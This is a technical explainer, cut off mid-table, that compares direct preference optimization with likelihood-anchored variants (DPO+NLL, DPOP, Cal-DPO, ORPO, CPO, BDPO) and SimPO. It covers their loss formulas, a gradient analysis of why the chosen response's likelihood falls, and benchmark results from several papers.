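# How likelihood-anchored variants of direct preference optimization compare with plain DPO and SimPO

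## What is being compared, and why was the chosen response anchored?

Direct preference optimization (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one of which a person or a strong model has judged better. The better response is called chosen and the other rejected. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) presented the method as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first train a separate reward model on the comparisons, then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce text that the reward model scores highly. Lower memory use is a large part of DPO's appeal. It keeps two models in memory at once, while RLHF keeps four, according to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024).

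DPO measures all change in the model being trained against a reference model, which is a frozen copy of the starting point. The starting point is usually a model that has already gone through supervised fine-tuning, which trains it to reproduce example answers.

Users of DPO soon noticed that training often made the chosen response less likely, even as it widened the gap between the chosen and rejected responses as intended. Several groups responded by adding a term to the loss, here called an anchor, that resists this fall. An anchor that keeps the probability up may not improve the model, so the natural baselines for testing it are plain DPO and SimPO, a later method that performs well without an anchor.

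### What the DPO loss leaves free

DPO assigns every response an implicit reward,

$$r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

where $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to response $y$ after prompt $x$, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the reference model's probability for the same response, and $\beta$ is a positive constant, often 0.1 or thereabouts. The implicit reward is positive if training has made the response more likely and negative if it has made it less likely. Write $y_w$ for the chosen response and $y_l$ for the rejected one. The preference margin is $r(y_w)-r(y_l)$, and the loss for one pair is

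$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(r(y_w)-r(y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The form comes from the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that a judge prefers one item to another is $\sigma$ of the difference in their rewards. The reward in DPO's derivation also includes a term that depends only on the prompt and is infeasible to compute. This term cancels in the subtraction, which makes DPO practical. The problem is that the subtraction also removes the absolute level of both rewards, so the loss can improve even while both fall. Reward accuracy, the share of pairs with a positive margin, ignores the absolute level too.

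A small example shows the gap. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1, as in the loss plots in *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025). Let $\beta$ be 0.1. Here are two possible outcomes of training.

| | Chosen | Rejected | All other responses | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| Both fall | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.79 | 0.616 |
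| Chosen rises | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.616 |

In the second row the chosen response has lost half its probability. Its implicit reward is $0.1\times\log(0.2/0.4)=-0.069$ and the rejected response's is $0.1\times\log(0.01/0.1)=-0.230$, so the margin is still positive, at 0.161. In the third row the chosen response's probability has doubled, but the loss is the same. In both rows the chosen response has gone from 4 times as likely as the rejected one to 20 times as likely, and with the reference model fixed, the loss depends only on that ratio.

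Cho and colleagues consider the limit in which the rejected response's probability goes to zero. The ratio then grows without bound, whatever happens to the chosen response, so training can make the loss arbitrarily low by suppressing the rejected response alone. The slope of the loss with respect to the rejected response's probability also contains a factor of one over that probability, so the rarer the rejected response already is, the more a further small cut lowers the loss.

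None of this proves that the chosen response's likelihood must fall in practice, but it often does. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* (2026) lists eleven earlier works that report the drop, and *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that the average likelihood of both the chosen and rejected responses fell on held-out test data as well as on the training pairs. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) called this likelihood displacement, and defined it as a decrease over training in both the preference loss and the average log-probability of the chosen responses.

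Their analysis also gives the clearest account of why it happens. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, that is, the directions in parameter space that raise each of them fastest. If the model trains on a single pair in very small steps, the chosen response changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)=c\,\big(\|g_w\|^2-\langle g_w,g_l\rangle\big),\qquad c>0.$$

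The first term directly raises the chosen response's probability. The second is a side effect of moving the parameters against $g_l$. If the two gradients overlap, pushing down the rejected response's probability also pushes down the chosen one's. When the overlap exceeds $\|g_w\|^2$, the chosen response's probability falls overall. Razin and colleagues trace the overlap to similarity between the model's internal representations of the two responses. An earlier guess at the cause, the number of words in which the responses differ, predicted little on ordinary preference data.

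Probabilities sum to one, so any probability that the chosen and rejected responses lose together goes to other responses. These may be harmless rewordings. Razin and colleagues trained models with DPO on a single prompt with one-token answers. When Llama-3-8B learned to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, and most of it went to variants such as lowercase "yes", a shift they call benign. When OLMo-1B learned to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and "Yes", the opposite of both answers, became more likely, which they call catastrophic. The lost probability can also go to whatever the model already found most likely. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) describes this as the squeezing effect, which occurs when training keeps lowering the probability of a rejected response that is already very unlikely. *Stable Preference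 Optimization* (2025) includes a theorem that a single DPO step can shift probability to the most likely response even if it is neither the chosen nor the rejected one. The probability can also go to text unlike anything in the training pairs, the danger that worries Cho and colleagues most.

Ren and Sutherland, who first analysed the squeezing effect, suggested that it causes likelihood displacement. Razin and colleagues reply that in the simplified linear model used in that analysis, which holds the prompt's representation fixed, the chosen response provably never loses probability, because the upward push on it outweighs the squeeze. This reply seems right within its limits. Squeezing can still explain where the probability ends up, but the cause of the fall must lie in how the representations change.

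People anchored the chosen response mostly because of mathematics. A preference pair in arithmetic may differ in only one token, as with "2 + 2 = 4" and "2 + 2 = 5", and there are few other correct answers that could gain the probability the chosen response loses. Razin and colleagues remark that almost any displacement is catastrophic in such tasks. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual rationale, which is that DPO can teach a model to tell correct reasoning from incorrect without teaching it to write the correct reasoning. The case for anchoring was weaker from the start in open-ended conversation. A question about how to spend a weekend in Rome has thousands of good answers, so a model can shift from one to another without getting worse.

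### The anchored losses and their unanchored rival

Anchors come in three kinds. One always applies, one applies only when the chosen response's probability falls below its probability under the reference model, and one pulls the implicit rewards toward fixed target values.

**Always on: DPO+NLL.** The plainest anchor is a supervised term, the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the chosen response, which is the same quantity that supervised fine-tuning minimizes. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024) adds it to the DPO loss with a weight $\alpha$:

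$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO+NLL}}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}-\alpha\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x).$$

The supervised term is meant to keep teaching the model to write the chosen response while DPO teaches it to avoid the rejected one. It adds $\alpha\|g_w\|^2$ to the rate equation above. This quantity is never negative, so it pushes the chosen response's likelihood up, but not necessarily by enough to offset the downward effect of the rejected response.

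**On only below the reference: DPOP.** Pal and colleagues introduced DPO-Positive in 2024, partly with arithmetic-style pairs in mind. In the notation of Cho and colleagues its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPOP}}=-\log\sigma\Big(r(y_w)-r(y_l)-\lambda\max\big(0,-r(y_w)\big)\Big).$$

DPOP is meant to leave the DPO loss unchanged as long as the chosen response is at least as likely as it was under the reference model, and to add a penalty when it is less likely. The penalty is inside the sigmoid, where it reduces the margin, so a large enough drop in the rejected response's likelihood can offset it. Cho and colleagues point out that the DPOP loss, like DPO's, still reaches its minimum when the rejected response's probability goes to zero and the chosen response's probability is anywhere above zero.

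**Pulling toward a target: Cal-DPO.** Calibrated DPO comes from Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Cal-DPO*, who start from the complaint that a loss on differences ignores the actual size of the rewards. Their loss adds two squared penalties:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{Cal\text{-}DPO}}=-\log\sigma(h_w-h_l)+\Big(h_w-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2+\Big(h_l+\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2,$$

where $h_w$ and $h_l$ are the log-ratios $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ of the chosen and rejected responses, without the factor $\beta$. The intent is to raise the chosen response to a set height above its reference probability and lower the rejected one by the same amount. On the log-ratio scale the targets are $+1/(2\beta)$ and $-1/(2\beta)$. Multiplied by $\beta$, they become implicit rewards of $+\tfrac12$ and $-\tfrac12$, which is how Xiao and colleagues define the reward of a better and a worse response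 when all they have is the comparison. Note that $\beta$ is absent from the first term, so it does a different job in Cal-DPO than in DPO: it sets how far away the targets are.

With $\beta=0.1$, the chosen response has to become $e^5$, or about 148, times as likely. That may be impossible for a one-word answer, but for a response of 300 tokens (the word fragments in which language models read and write) it means raising each token's probability by less than two percent. Cal-DPO is also the only one of these anchors that limits how far the rejected response's likelihood falls, since it penalizes overshooting the lower target as much as falling short of it.

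Running the earlier example through the anchored losses gives the following, with $\alpha=1$ for DPO+NLL, $\lambda=5$ for DPOP and $\beta=0.1$ throughout.

| | Start | Both fall | Chosen rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| DPO+NLL | 1.61 | 2.23 | 0.84 |
| DPOP | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| Cal-DPO | 50.7 | 39.9 | 35.4 |

All three anchored losses are lower when the chosen response rises than when both responses fall. The joint fall raises the DPO+NLL and DPOP losses above their starting values. It lowers the Cal-DPO loss, because the drop in the rejected response brings it closer to its own separate target. The joint fall would also lower the DPO+NLL loss if $\alpha$ were below about 0.11, and the DPOP loss if $\lambda$ were below about 2.3. Even at $\lambda=5$, it would lower the DPOP loss if the rejected response's probability fell below roughly 0.0016 instead of stopping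 at 0.01. How strongly each anchor acts over a full training run has to be tested by experiment.

Two further methods contain a supervised term by design, so they belong with DPO+NLL among the always-on anchors, though neither began as a repair to DPO. Contrastive preference optimization (CPO) comes from machine translation. Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, wanted to avoid the memory and time that a reference model costs, and replaced it with a uniform distribution, whose two terms cancel:

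$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CPO}}=-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[\ell(y_w)-\ell(y_l)\big]\Big)-\lambda\,\ell(y_w),\qquad \ell(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x).$$

The method aims to make the model prefer the better translation without using a reference model, while staying close to the preferred translations overall. The supervised term, which has $\lambda=1$ in the original, enters the derivation as a constraint that keeps the model near the distribution of those translations. This constraint partly replaces the reference model, but it ties the model to the chosen data, whereas DPO ties it to the model from which training started.

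ORPO, short for odds ratio preference optimization, approaches from the opposite side. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, fine-tuned a small model, OPT-350M, on chosen responses only and watched the rejected responses become more likely at the same time. Supervised training teaches the general manner of a dialogue, and good and bad replies share most of it. Their remedy keeps the supervised loss as the main ingredient and adds a mild penalty:

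$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ORPO}}=-\log p(y_w)-\lambda\log\sigma\left(\log\frac{p(y_w)}{1-p(y_w)}-\log\frac{p(y_l)}{1-p(y_l)}\right),$$

where $p(y)=\exp\big(\tfrac{1}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big)$ is the geometric mean of the token probabilities and $|y|$ is the number of tokens. The intent is to do supervised fine-tuning and preference learning in one stage, with just enough contrast to hold the rejected style back. Hong and colleagues set $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 0.25 for their models of 2.7 to 7 billion parameters. To call the supervised term an anchor in ORPO is a slight stretch, then, since it makes up most of the loss. *RainbowPO* (2024) nonetheless groups it with CPO, as another method with a supervised loss and no reference model, and for comparing outcomes the grouping is fair.

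SimPO has none of this. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, define its loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}}=-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[\log p(y_w)-\log p(y_l)\big]-\gamma\Big),$$

where $p(y)$ is the same geometric mean as in ORPO's loss, so $\log p(y)$ is the response's log-probability divided by its length.

SimPO aims to rank responses by their average log-probability per token, which is close to the quantity that guides generation, and to make the chosen response win by at least a target margin $\gamma$. DPO's implicit reward can rank responses differently from their average log-probability. In experiments by Meng and colleagues, the rejected response had the higher average log-probability in almost half of the training pairs where DPO gave the chosen response the higher implicit reward. Dividing by length matters a good deal, because without it their models began to produce long,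 repetitive text.

Nothing in the SimPO loss keeps the likelihood of the chosen response from falling. When the two responses are equally long, the loss too depends only on the ratio of their likelihoods, so it gives the two outcomes in the example the same score. Meng and colleagues observed that a larger $\gamma$ tends to lower the average likelihood of chosen responses. They rely on a small learning rate and varied data to keep the model near its starting point, and concede that in principle the model could reach a low loss and still degenerate. In practice, SimPO beat DPO on AlpacaEval 2 in all four of their setups, which makes it the obvious comparison for testing whether an anchor is necessary. They also suggest that adding a supervised term like DPOP's to SimPO might help on reasoning tasks.

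Some of these names are used for more than one method, so it is safest to check the formula behind any result labeled "CPO", "RPO" or "IRPO". Meng and colleagues note that SimPO without its length normalization resembles CPO, and some studies now use "CPO" for SimPO plus a supervised term. That version has length normalization and a target margin, which the translation method above lacks. "RPO" is more confusing. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* uses it for DPO plus a supervised term, following *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, whereas Razin and colleagues use it for a method from a different paper, by Liu and colleagues, that also contains a supervised term. "IRPO" also refers to more than one method, including the iterative reasoning one.

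### Data and benchmarks

Preference pairs differ in who wrote the responses. On-policy data are responses sampled from the model in training, which people or another model then rank. Off-policy data come from other sources, typically a fixed collection of answers by other models or by people. Many experiments fall in between. In their "Base" set-up, Meng and colleagues train a starting model on one public dataset and then run preference training on the existing pairs of another, UltraFeedback. In their "Instruct" set-up, they sample five responses from a finished chat model for each UltraFeedback prompt, score them with a ranking model, and keep the best and the worst. They describe this as closer to on-policy, but not fully so, because they sample only once and the model changes during training. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* samples again from the current model at every round.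 The CPO data mix sources within each pair. Each sentence has three translations, one by a human, one by GPT-4 and one by the model that Xu and colleagues went on to train, and the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring form the pair.

Whether the data are on-policy or off-policy affects anchoring in two ways. First, an off-policy rejected response may be text that the model would almost never have produced, and lowering the probability of already improbable text triggers the squeezing effect. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) argues that on-policy DPO suffers less from this effect for that reason. Second, the supervised term reinforces the model's own better answers when the data are on-policy, but trains it on text from another source when they are off-policy.

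Five scores on four benchmarks recur in the comparisons:

- AlpacaEval 2 has GPT-4 Turbo compare the model's answers to 805 questions with GPT-4 Turbo's own answers. The share of wins is the raw win rate, and the length-controlled win rate is the same score after a statistical correction for answer length.
- Arena-Hard puts 500 technical problem-solving queries to the model and has GPT-4 Turbo compare the answers with those of an older GPT-4, with no correction for length.
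- MT-Bench has GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo grade answers to 80 questions from 1 to 10 without an opponent, and Meng and colleagues found that it separates methods poorly.
- GSM8K consists of grade-school mathematics word problems, and the score is the share of correct final answers.

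## Do the anchors keep the chosen response likely?

The anchors mostly keep the chosen response likely. In experiments on real language models, DPO+NLL, DPOP and Cal-DPO all made the chosen response more likely over training, on data where plain DPO often made it less likely. They differ in how strongly they raise its likelihood, and a strong anchor can move the model far from its starting point.

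### How reliably plain DPO lowers it

Without an anchor, a chosen response that starts to lose probability tends to keep losing it. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* tracked individual chosen responses over four passes through the data with DPO. Of the responses that became less likely in the first pass, 99.63% kept falling in each of the next three. With SquaredPO, the loss the paper proposes, the figure was 4.21%. SquaredPO strengthens the pull back toward the reference model for any chosen response that has lost probability, so it works as a kind of anchor.

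However, the likelihood of some chosen responses never falls. In *3D-Properties*, Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024) trained two Baichuan2 models with plain DPO on mathematics problems and varied who wrote the responses. The table gives the chosen response's average log-probability per token before and after training.

| Chosen response from | Rejected response from | 13B model | 33B model |
|---|---|---|---|
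| Baichuan2-33B | Baichuan2-33B | −0.918 → −0.968 | −0.360 → −0.363 |
| Dataset solutions | Baichuan2-33B | −1.678 → −1.627 | −1.431 → −1.273 |
| Baichuan2-33B | Qwen1.5-7B | −0.946 → −0.879 | −0.346 → −0.344 |
| Dataset solutions | Qwen1.5-7B | −1.747 → −1.662 | −1.284 → −1.227 |

The chosen response became less likely only when the same model had written both responses, and then only slightly. A plausible reason is that two answers from one model resemble each other more, and Razin and colleagues traced the fall to that kind of similarity. The same setting also gave both models their best average mathematics scores, so a falling likelihood does not always mean a worse model.

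### How hard each loss pushes

The chosen response's likelihood falls when the overlap $\langle g_w,g_l\rangle$ exceeds $\|g_w\|^2$. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) adds a matching condition for the rejected response, whose likelihood falls only if the overlap is below $\|g_l\|^2$. The overlap cannot exceed the product of the two gradients' lengths, so the chosen response's likelihood can fall only if the rejected response has the longer gradient. According to the paper, the rejected response's gradient is often longer.

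An anchor changes this balance by changing the weights on the two gradients. Write $m=r(y_w)-r(y_l)$ for the preference margin. The derivative of $-\log\sigma(m)$ is $-\sigma(-m)$, and each implicit reward changes $\beta$ times as fast as the log-probability behind it. A step of gradient descent on the DPO loss therefore moves the parameters in the direction

$$\beta\,\sigma\big(r(y_l)-r(y_w)\big)\,(g_w-g_l).$$

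The supervised term contributes $\alpha g_w$, so for DPO+NLL the direction is

$$\Big[\beta\,\sigma\big(r(y_l)-r(y_w)\big)+\alpha\Big]g_w-\beta\,\sigma\big(r(y_l)-r(y_w)\big)\,g_l.$$

With $\beta=0.1$ and $\alpha=1$, the DPO part of the weight on the chosen response starts at 0.05, because both implicit rewards are zero and the sigmoid is 0.5. By the time the margin reaches 3, the sigmoid has dropped to 0.047 and the DPO part to about 0.005. The supervised part stays at 1, so it goes from 20 times as large as the DPO part to about 200 times as large. Cho and colleagues make this argument and conclude that the supervised term dominates training and raises the risk of overfitting.

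Yan and colleagues reach a similar result by analyzing the loss as a function of the chosen and rejected responses' probabilities. As the rejected response's probability goes to zero, so does the slope of the DPO loss with respect to the chosen response's probability. Adding a supervised term keeps that slope away from zero. They show that SimPO's tendency to raise the chosen response's probability weakens in the same way as DPO's.

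Both groups also stress, correctly, that the slope with respect to the rejected response's probability grows without limit, but this overstates how extreme DPO's parameter updates are. A change in the parameters moves a probability in proportion to its current size, which cancels the growing factor. In the formulas above, the weight on $g_l$ never exceeds $\beta$, and in plain DPO it shrinks in step with the weight on $g_w$. Yan and colleagues likewise find in an appendix that the token-level gradients of the two responses are on the same scale.

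The weight on $g_w$ divided by the weight on $g_l$ is a simple measure of an anchor's strength. The chosen response becomes less likely only when the overlap exceeds this ratio times $\|g_w\|^2$. The figures below assume a single pair, very small steps and $\beta=0.1$.

| Loss | At the start | At a margin of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1 | 1 |
| DPO+NLL, $\alpha=0.01$ | 1.2 | 3.1 |
| DPO+NLL, $\alpha=1$ | 21 | 212 |
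| DPO+NLL, $\alpha=1$, divided by a length of 200 tokens | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| DPOP, $\lambda=5$, chosen response below its reference probability | 6 | 6 |

The fourth row matters because *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* divides its supervised term by the length of the response. For a 200-token answer, its $\alpha$ of 1 is equivalent to a weight of only 0.005 on the undivided term. Cho and colleagues don't divide by length, so the same $\alpha$ can make the anchor weak in the first method and overwhelming in the second.

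DPOP's penalty is zero when the chosen response is at least as likely as under the reference model. When it is less likely, the penalty multiplies the weight on its log-probability by $1+\lambda$, or six for $\lambda=5$. This strongly discourages the chosen response's probability from falling below the reference, but doesn't prevent it. With $\lambda=5$, the DPOP loss stays below its starting value as long as the chosen response's log-probability has fallen by less than a sixth as much as the rejected one's, so the allowed drop grows without limit as the rejected response's probability goes to zero.

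Cal-DPO is harder to judge from its formula, but with its usual settings it should be a weak anchor. At the start it pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down with equal weight, as plain DPO does. It protects the chosen response only later, as the rejected response nears its own target and the push on it fades. With $\beta=0.1$ that target is a log-ratio of −5. But Xiao and colleagues typically set $\beta$ to 0.001, which puts the targets at +500 for the chosen response and −500 for the rejected one. A 300-token response with an average log-probability of −1 per token could gain only 300 even if the model became certain of it, so it could not reach the upper target. If the rejected response's log-ratio has dropped to −100 and the chosen one's is still zero, the upward push is only 1.25 times the downward one.

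### Tests on a toy task and a small model

Cho and colleagues ran the most detailed comparison of DPO, DPO+NLL and DPOP. They first mapped each loss over all combinations of chosen and rejected probability, with the reference model's probabilities fixed at 0.4 and 0.1. At $\alpha=0.01$ and $\alpha=0.1$, the DPO+NLL map looks like DPO's, with the lowest losses where the rejected probability is near zero. At $\alpha=1$, the loss also clearly falls as the chosen probability rises. At $\alpha=10$, the supervised term dominates the loss, and they warn that the model would move far from the reference.

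These maps show how steep the loss is, but they can mislead readers about where training would end. For any $\alpha$ above zero, the DPO+NLL loss is lowest in the same corner, where the chosen response has probability 1 and the rejected one 0. A larger $\alpha$ only makes the slope toward that corner steeper.

Their toy task tests how training affects responses outside the preference pairs. A small, randomly initialized neural network assigns probabilities to four responses for each of four prompts. For each prompt, two responses form the preference pair and the other two are unseen in training. DPO lowered the probabilities of both the chosen and the rejected response. DPOP kept the chosen response's probability from falling but barely raised it, and on one prompt it stayed almost exactly at its reference value. Since DPOP also drove the rejected response's probability toward zero, some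 of the freed probability went to unseen responses. DPO+NLL raised the probability of the chosen response and lowered those of the unseen ones. The gradient weights would suggest these results, since DPOP keeps the chosen response's probability from falling, while the supervised term in DPO+NLL pushes it up.

The results differed somewhat when Cho and colleagues trained a real model, Qwen 0.5B, on one percent of UltraFeedback (roughly 640 pairs) for 100 epochs, with $\beta=0.1$, $\alpha=1$ and $\lambda=5$. DPO lowered the log-probabilities of both responses and their combined probability. DPO+NLL and DPOP made the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely. DPOP can do this because the DPO part of its loss still pushes the chosen response's probability up, and the penalty only has to prevent occasional drops.

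DPO+NLL went much further than DPOP, pushing the probability of the chosen response toward 1. Cho and colleagues also measured how far each trained model's outputs had moved from the reference model's. This Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence was 372 for DPO, 347 for DPO+NLL and 240 for DPOP, so anchoring the chosen response with a supervised term did little to keep this model near its starting point. When asked to solve $X^2+3=12$, the DPO model kept repeating one equation, the DPO+NLL model produced a string of meaningless fractions, and the DPOP model answered 0.8.

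This stress test used a learning rate 50 to 100 times as high as in the main experiments by Cho and colleagues, which ran for at most three epochs. Its results are better evidence of where each loss eventually leads than of what would happen in a normal training run.

### Bounding the rejected response instead

Cho and colleagues used these results to argue for their own method, Bounded DPO (BDPO), so they had an interest in showing the older anchors at their worst. BDPO has no term that directly rewards a higher chosen probability. It limits what the model can gain by suppressing the rejected response:

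$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BDPO}}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{mix}}(y_l\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right),$$

$$\pi_{\mathrm{mix}}=\lambda\pi_\theta+(1-\lambda)\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}.$$

The mixture that replaces the trained model's probability for the rejected response can never fall below $(1-\lambda)$ times the reference probability, even if the trained model gives that response no probability. With $\lambda=0.5$ and $\beta=0.1$, reducing the rejected response's probability to zero lowers the loss from 0.693 to only 0.659. Any further reduction must come from raising the chosen response's probability.

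The push on the rejected response also weakens as that response becomes less likely. At the start, with $\lambda=0.5$, the overlap must exceed twice $\|g_w\|^2$ before the chosen response's probability falls. Once the rejected response has dropped to a tenth of its reference probability, the overlap must exceed eleven times $\|g_w\|^2$. In a long response, a tiny change per token is enough to cause that tenfold drop.

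Cho and colleagues prove that the chosen response's probability cannot drop below $(1-\lambda)$ times its reference value, or half that value when $\lambda=0.5$, provided that every training step lowers the loss. The proof covers a single preference pair. On a full dataset, the average loss can improve while one pair gets worse, so the guarantee does not hold for each response. Cho and colleagues also prove that the BDPO loss is lowest when the chosen response has probability 1 and the rejected one 0. DPO+NLL moves toward the same solution, so BDPO would also move far from the reference model if training went on long enough. It does so more slowly, because its push on the chosen response never exceeds $\beta$. In the 100-epoch run, the BDPO model had a KL divergence of 177, the lowest of the four, and solved the equation.

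The benchmark results come from ordinary training runs. IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, and its score here is the average of four accuracy measures. The models tested on GSM8K were trained on UltraInteract, a dataset of reasoning problems.

| Loss | IFEval, 0.5B | IFEval, 7B | GSM8K, 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.25 | 72.73 | 27.45 |
| DPO+NLL | 25.95 | 73.53 | 26.91 |
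| DPOP | 26.46 | 72.46 | 29.04 |
| BDPO | 27.15 | 74.28 | 29.95 |

BDPO beat the runner-up in every column by 0.7 to 0.9 points. Cho and colleagues ran each configuration once and reported the best combination of learning rate and epoch count for each method. With about 1,300 test problems in GSM8K, sampling error alone is around 1.2 points per score, so these leads are weak evidence that BDPO is better. The two older anchors each beat plain DPO in two columns and lost to it in the third. DPO+NLL had raised the likelihood of the chosen response most in the stress test but did worse than plain DPO on GSM8K, so a higher chosen likelihood did not reliably bring a better score.

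### Curves from the papers that introduced the anchors

Larger models behaved much the same way. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* trained Llama-2-70b-chat on its own solutions, pairing correct ones with incorrect ones. On GSM8K, plain DPO lowered the log-probability of the chosen solutions. The drop was larger when the model had first been through supervised fine-tuning on those solutions, because that training had already made them likely. DPO+NLL raised the chosen solutions' log-probability with or without the earlier fine-tuning. The gap between chosen and rejected solutions kept growing under both methods.

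On two other datasets, ARC-Challenge (school science questions) and MATH (competition problems), the chosen solutions' log-probability barely rose under plain DPO but rose clearly under DPO+NLL, so the anchor increased it rather than preventing a fall.

The GSM8K curves also show why the contrast with the rejected response is needed. Supervised fine-tuning on the correct solutions alone raised the likelihood of incorrect solutions almost as much as that of correct ones. DPO+NLL raised the likelihood of correct solutions and lowered that of incorrect ones. The paper cautions that both kinds of solution were already fairly likely under the model, which had generated most of them, and leaves open whether the supervised term is necessary for responses from other sources.

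Xiao and colleagues plotted implicit rewards, which are negative for a response that has lost probability. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model on UltraFeedback and a smaller Pythia model on summaries of Reddit posts. In both cases, the chosen response's reward fell below zero under DPO. Under Cal-DPO it stayed positive and kept rising, while the rejected response's reward fell. This result is better than the arithmetic for $\beta=0.001$ would predict. This may be because the two gradients overlapped only slightly too much in these runs, so a weak anchor was enough.

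### How strong the anchor has to be

The reasoning experiments support the same conclusion. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* chose $\alpha=1$ after trying values from 0.25 to 2, but because its anchor is divided by length, it adds only about a tenth to the initial push on a 200-token solution. That was enough to make the likelihood of the chosen solutions rise instead of fall on GSM8K. Cho and colleagues' version, which does not divide by length, also stops the fall at $\alpha=1$, but its anchor seems far stronger than necessary. They argue against $\alpha=0.1$ and below using loss maps, without training curves at those values. The gradient weights suggest that even $\alpha=0.01$ could suffice when the overlap is only slightly too large, since the supervised term grows relative to the DPO term as the margin increases.

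DPOP with $\lambda=5$ kept the chosen response at or above its reference probability in both the toy task and the 0.5B model. If the aim is only to prevent a fall, DPOP is a better choice than a supervised term, because it changes the DPO loss only when the chosen response drops below its reference probability. A supervised term keeps pushing that probability up even when it is well above the reference, which is useful only if the chosen response is worth imitating.

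## How much preference learning does an anchor cost?

An anchor that keeps the likelihood of the chosen response high can also keep the model from learning which response is better. In the most direct test so far, DPOP produced only about a quarter of plain DPO's improvement on AlpacaEval 2. Adding a supervised term to SimPO usually reduced performance less, and in one setting it improved performance a great deal.

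### A direct test on two chat models

In *Towards Improved Preference Optimization Pipeline*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct with DPO, DPOP, SimPO and a method they call CPO. Their CPO adds a supervised term, divided by length, to SimPO, so this report calls it SimPO+NLL.

The data were close to on-policy because the starting model wrote the answers, five for each UltraFeedback prompt. A ranker then picked the preference pair from those five. Chen and colleagues tried three rankers, one of which was ArmoRM, a reward model that scores each answer separately. The other two were Llama-3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, which compared two answers at a time and carried the winner into the next comparison.

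Each run lasted one epoch. Chen and colleagues found the unanchored methods extremely sensitive to the learning rate, so they searched eight values for every method. Because they had little access to GPT-4, they used Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct as the judge on both AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. Their scores are therefore not comparable with those in other papers.

In the training curves, anchoring limited the fall in the chosen responses' likelihood but lowered reward accuracy. Under plain DPO, the margin and reward accuracy rose while the chosen responses lost likelihood. DPOP with $\lambda=0.5$ reduced that loss but had lower reward accuracy. The penalty in these runs omits the factor $\beta$, so at $\beta=0.1$ this setting is as strong as $\lambda=5$ in the formula given earlier. With $\lambda=5$ in these runs, the chosen likelihood never fell, and reward accuracy was considerably lower than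 DPO's. SimPO behaved the same way. A supervised term with weight 0.5 reduced both the fall in likelihood and the reward accuracy, and a weight of 1 cut the accuracy sharply.

The gradients suggest why. For a single pair and very small steps, a supervised term with weight $\alpha$ moves the parameters along $\alpha g_w$. This changes the gap between the two log-probabilities at the rate

$$\alpha\big(\|g_w\|^2-\langle g_w,g_l\rangle\big).$$

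The rate is negative when the overlap exceeds $\|g_w\|^2$, which is also when plain DPO lowers the chosen response's likelihood. On those pairs, each supervised step raises the rejected response's likelihood more than the chosen one's, so the anchor narrows the margin, though it widens it on all others. Chen and colleagues' data are a hard case for anchoring because they pair answers sampled from the same model, which tend to be alike. The margin need not narrow on other data. When *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* trained on mathematics with a supervised term, the margin kept growing.

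### Win rates

The benchmark scores mostly follow the curves. The figure in brackets is the starting model's score.

| Model and benchmark | Ranker | DPO | DPOP | SimPO | SimPO+NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, AlpacaEval 2 (47.6) | ArmoRM | 58.1 | 48.9 | 65.2 | 55.7 |
| | Llama 8B | 72.9 | 54.7 | 66.8 | 82.9 |
| | Llama 70B | 73.1 | 54.2 | 85.3 | 79.7 |
| Llama, Arena-Hard (71.4) | ArmoRM | 79.9 | 71.3 | 84.1 | 74.0 |
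| | Llama 8B | 80.7 | 71.6 | 80.0 | 85.9 |
| | Llama 70B | 80.5 | 73.9 | 89.3 | 83.4 |
| Mistral, AlpacaEval 2 (25.0) | ArmoRM | 38.1 | 28.7 | 49.9 | 28.8 |
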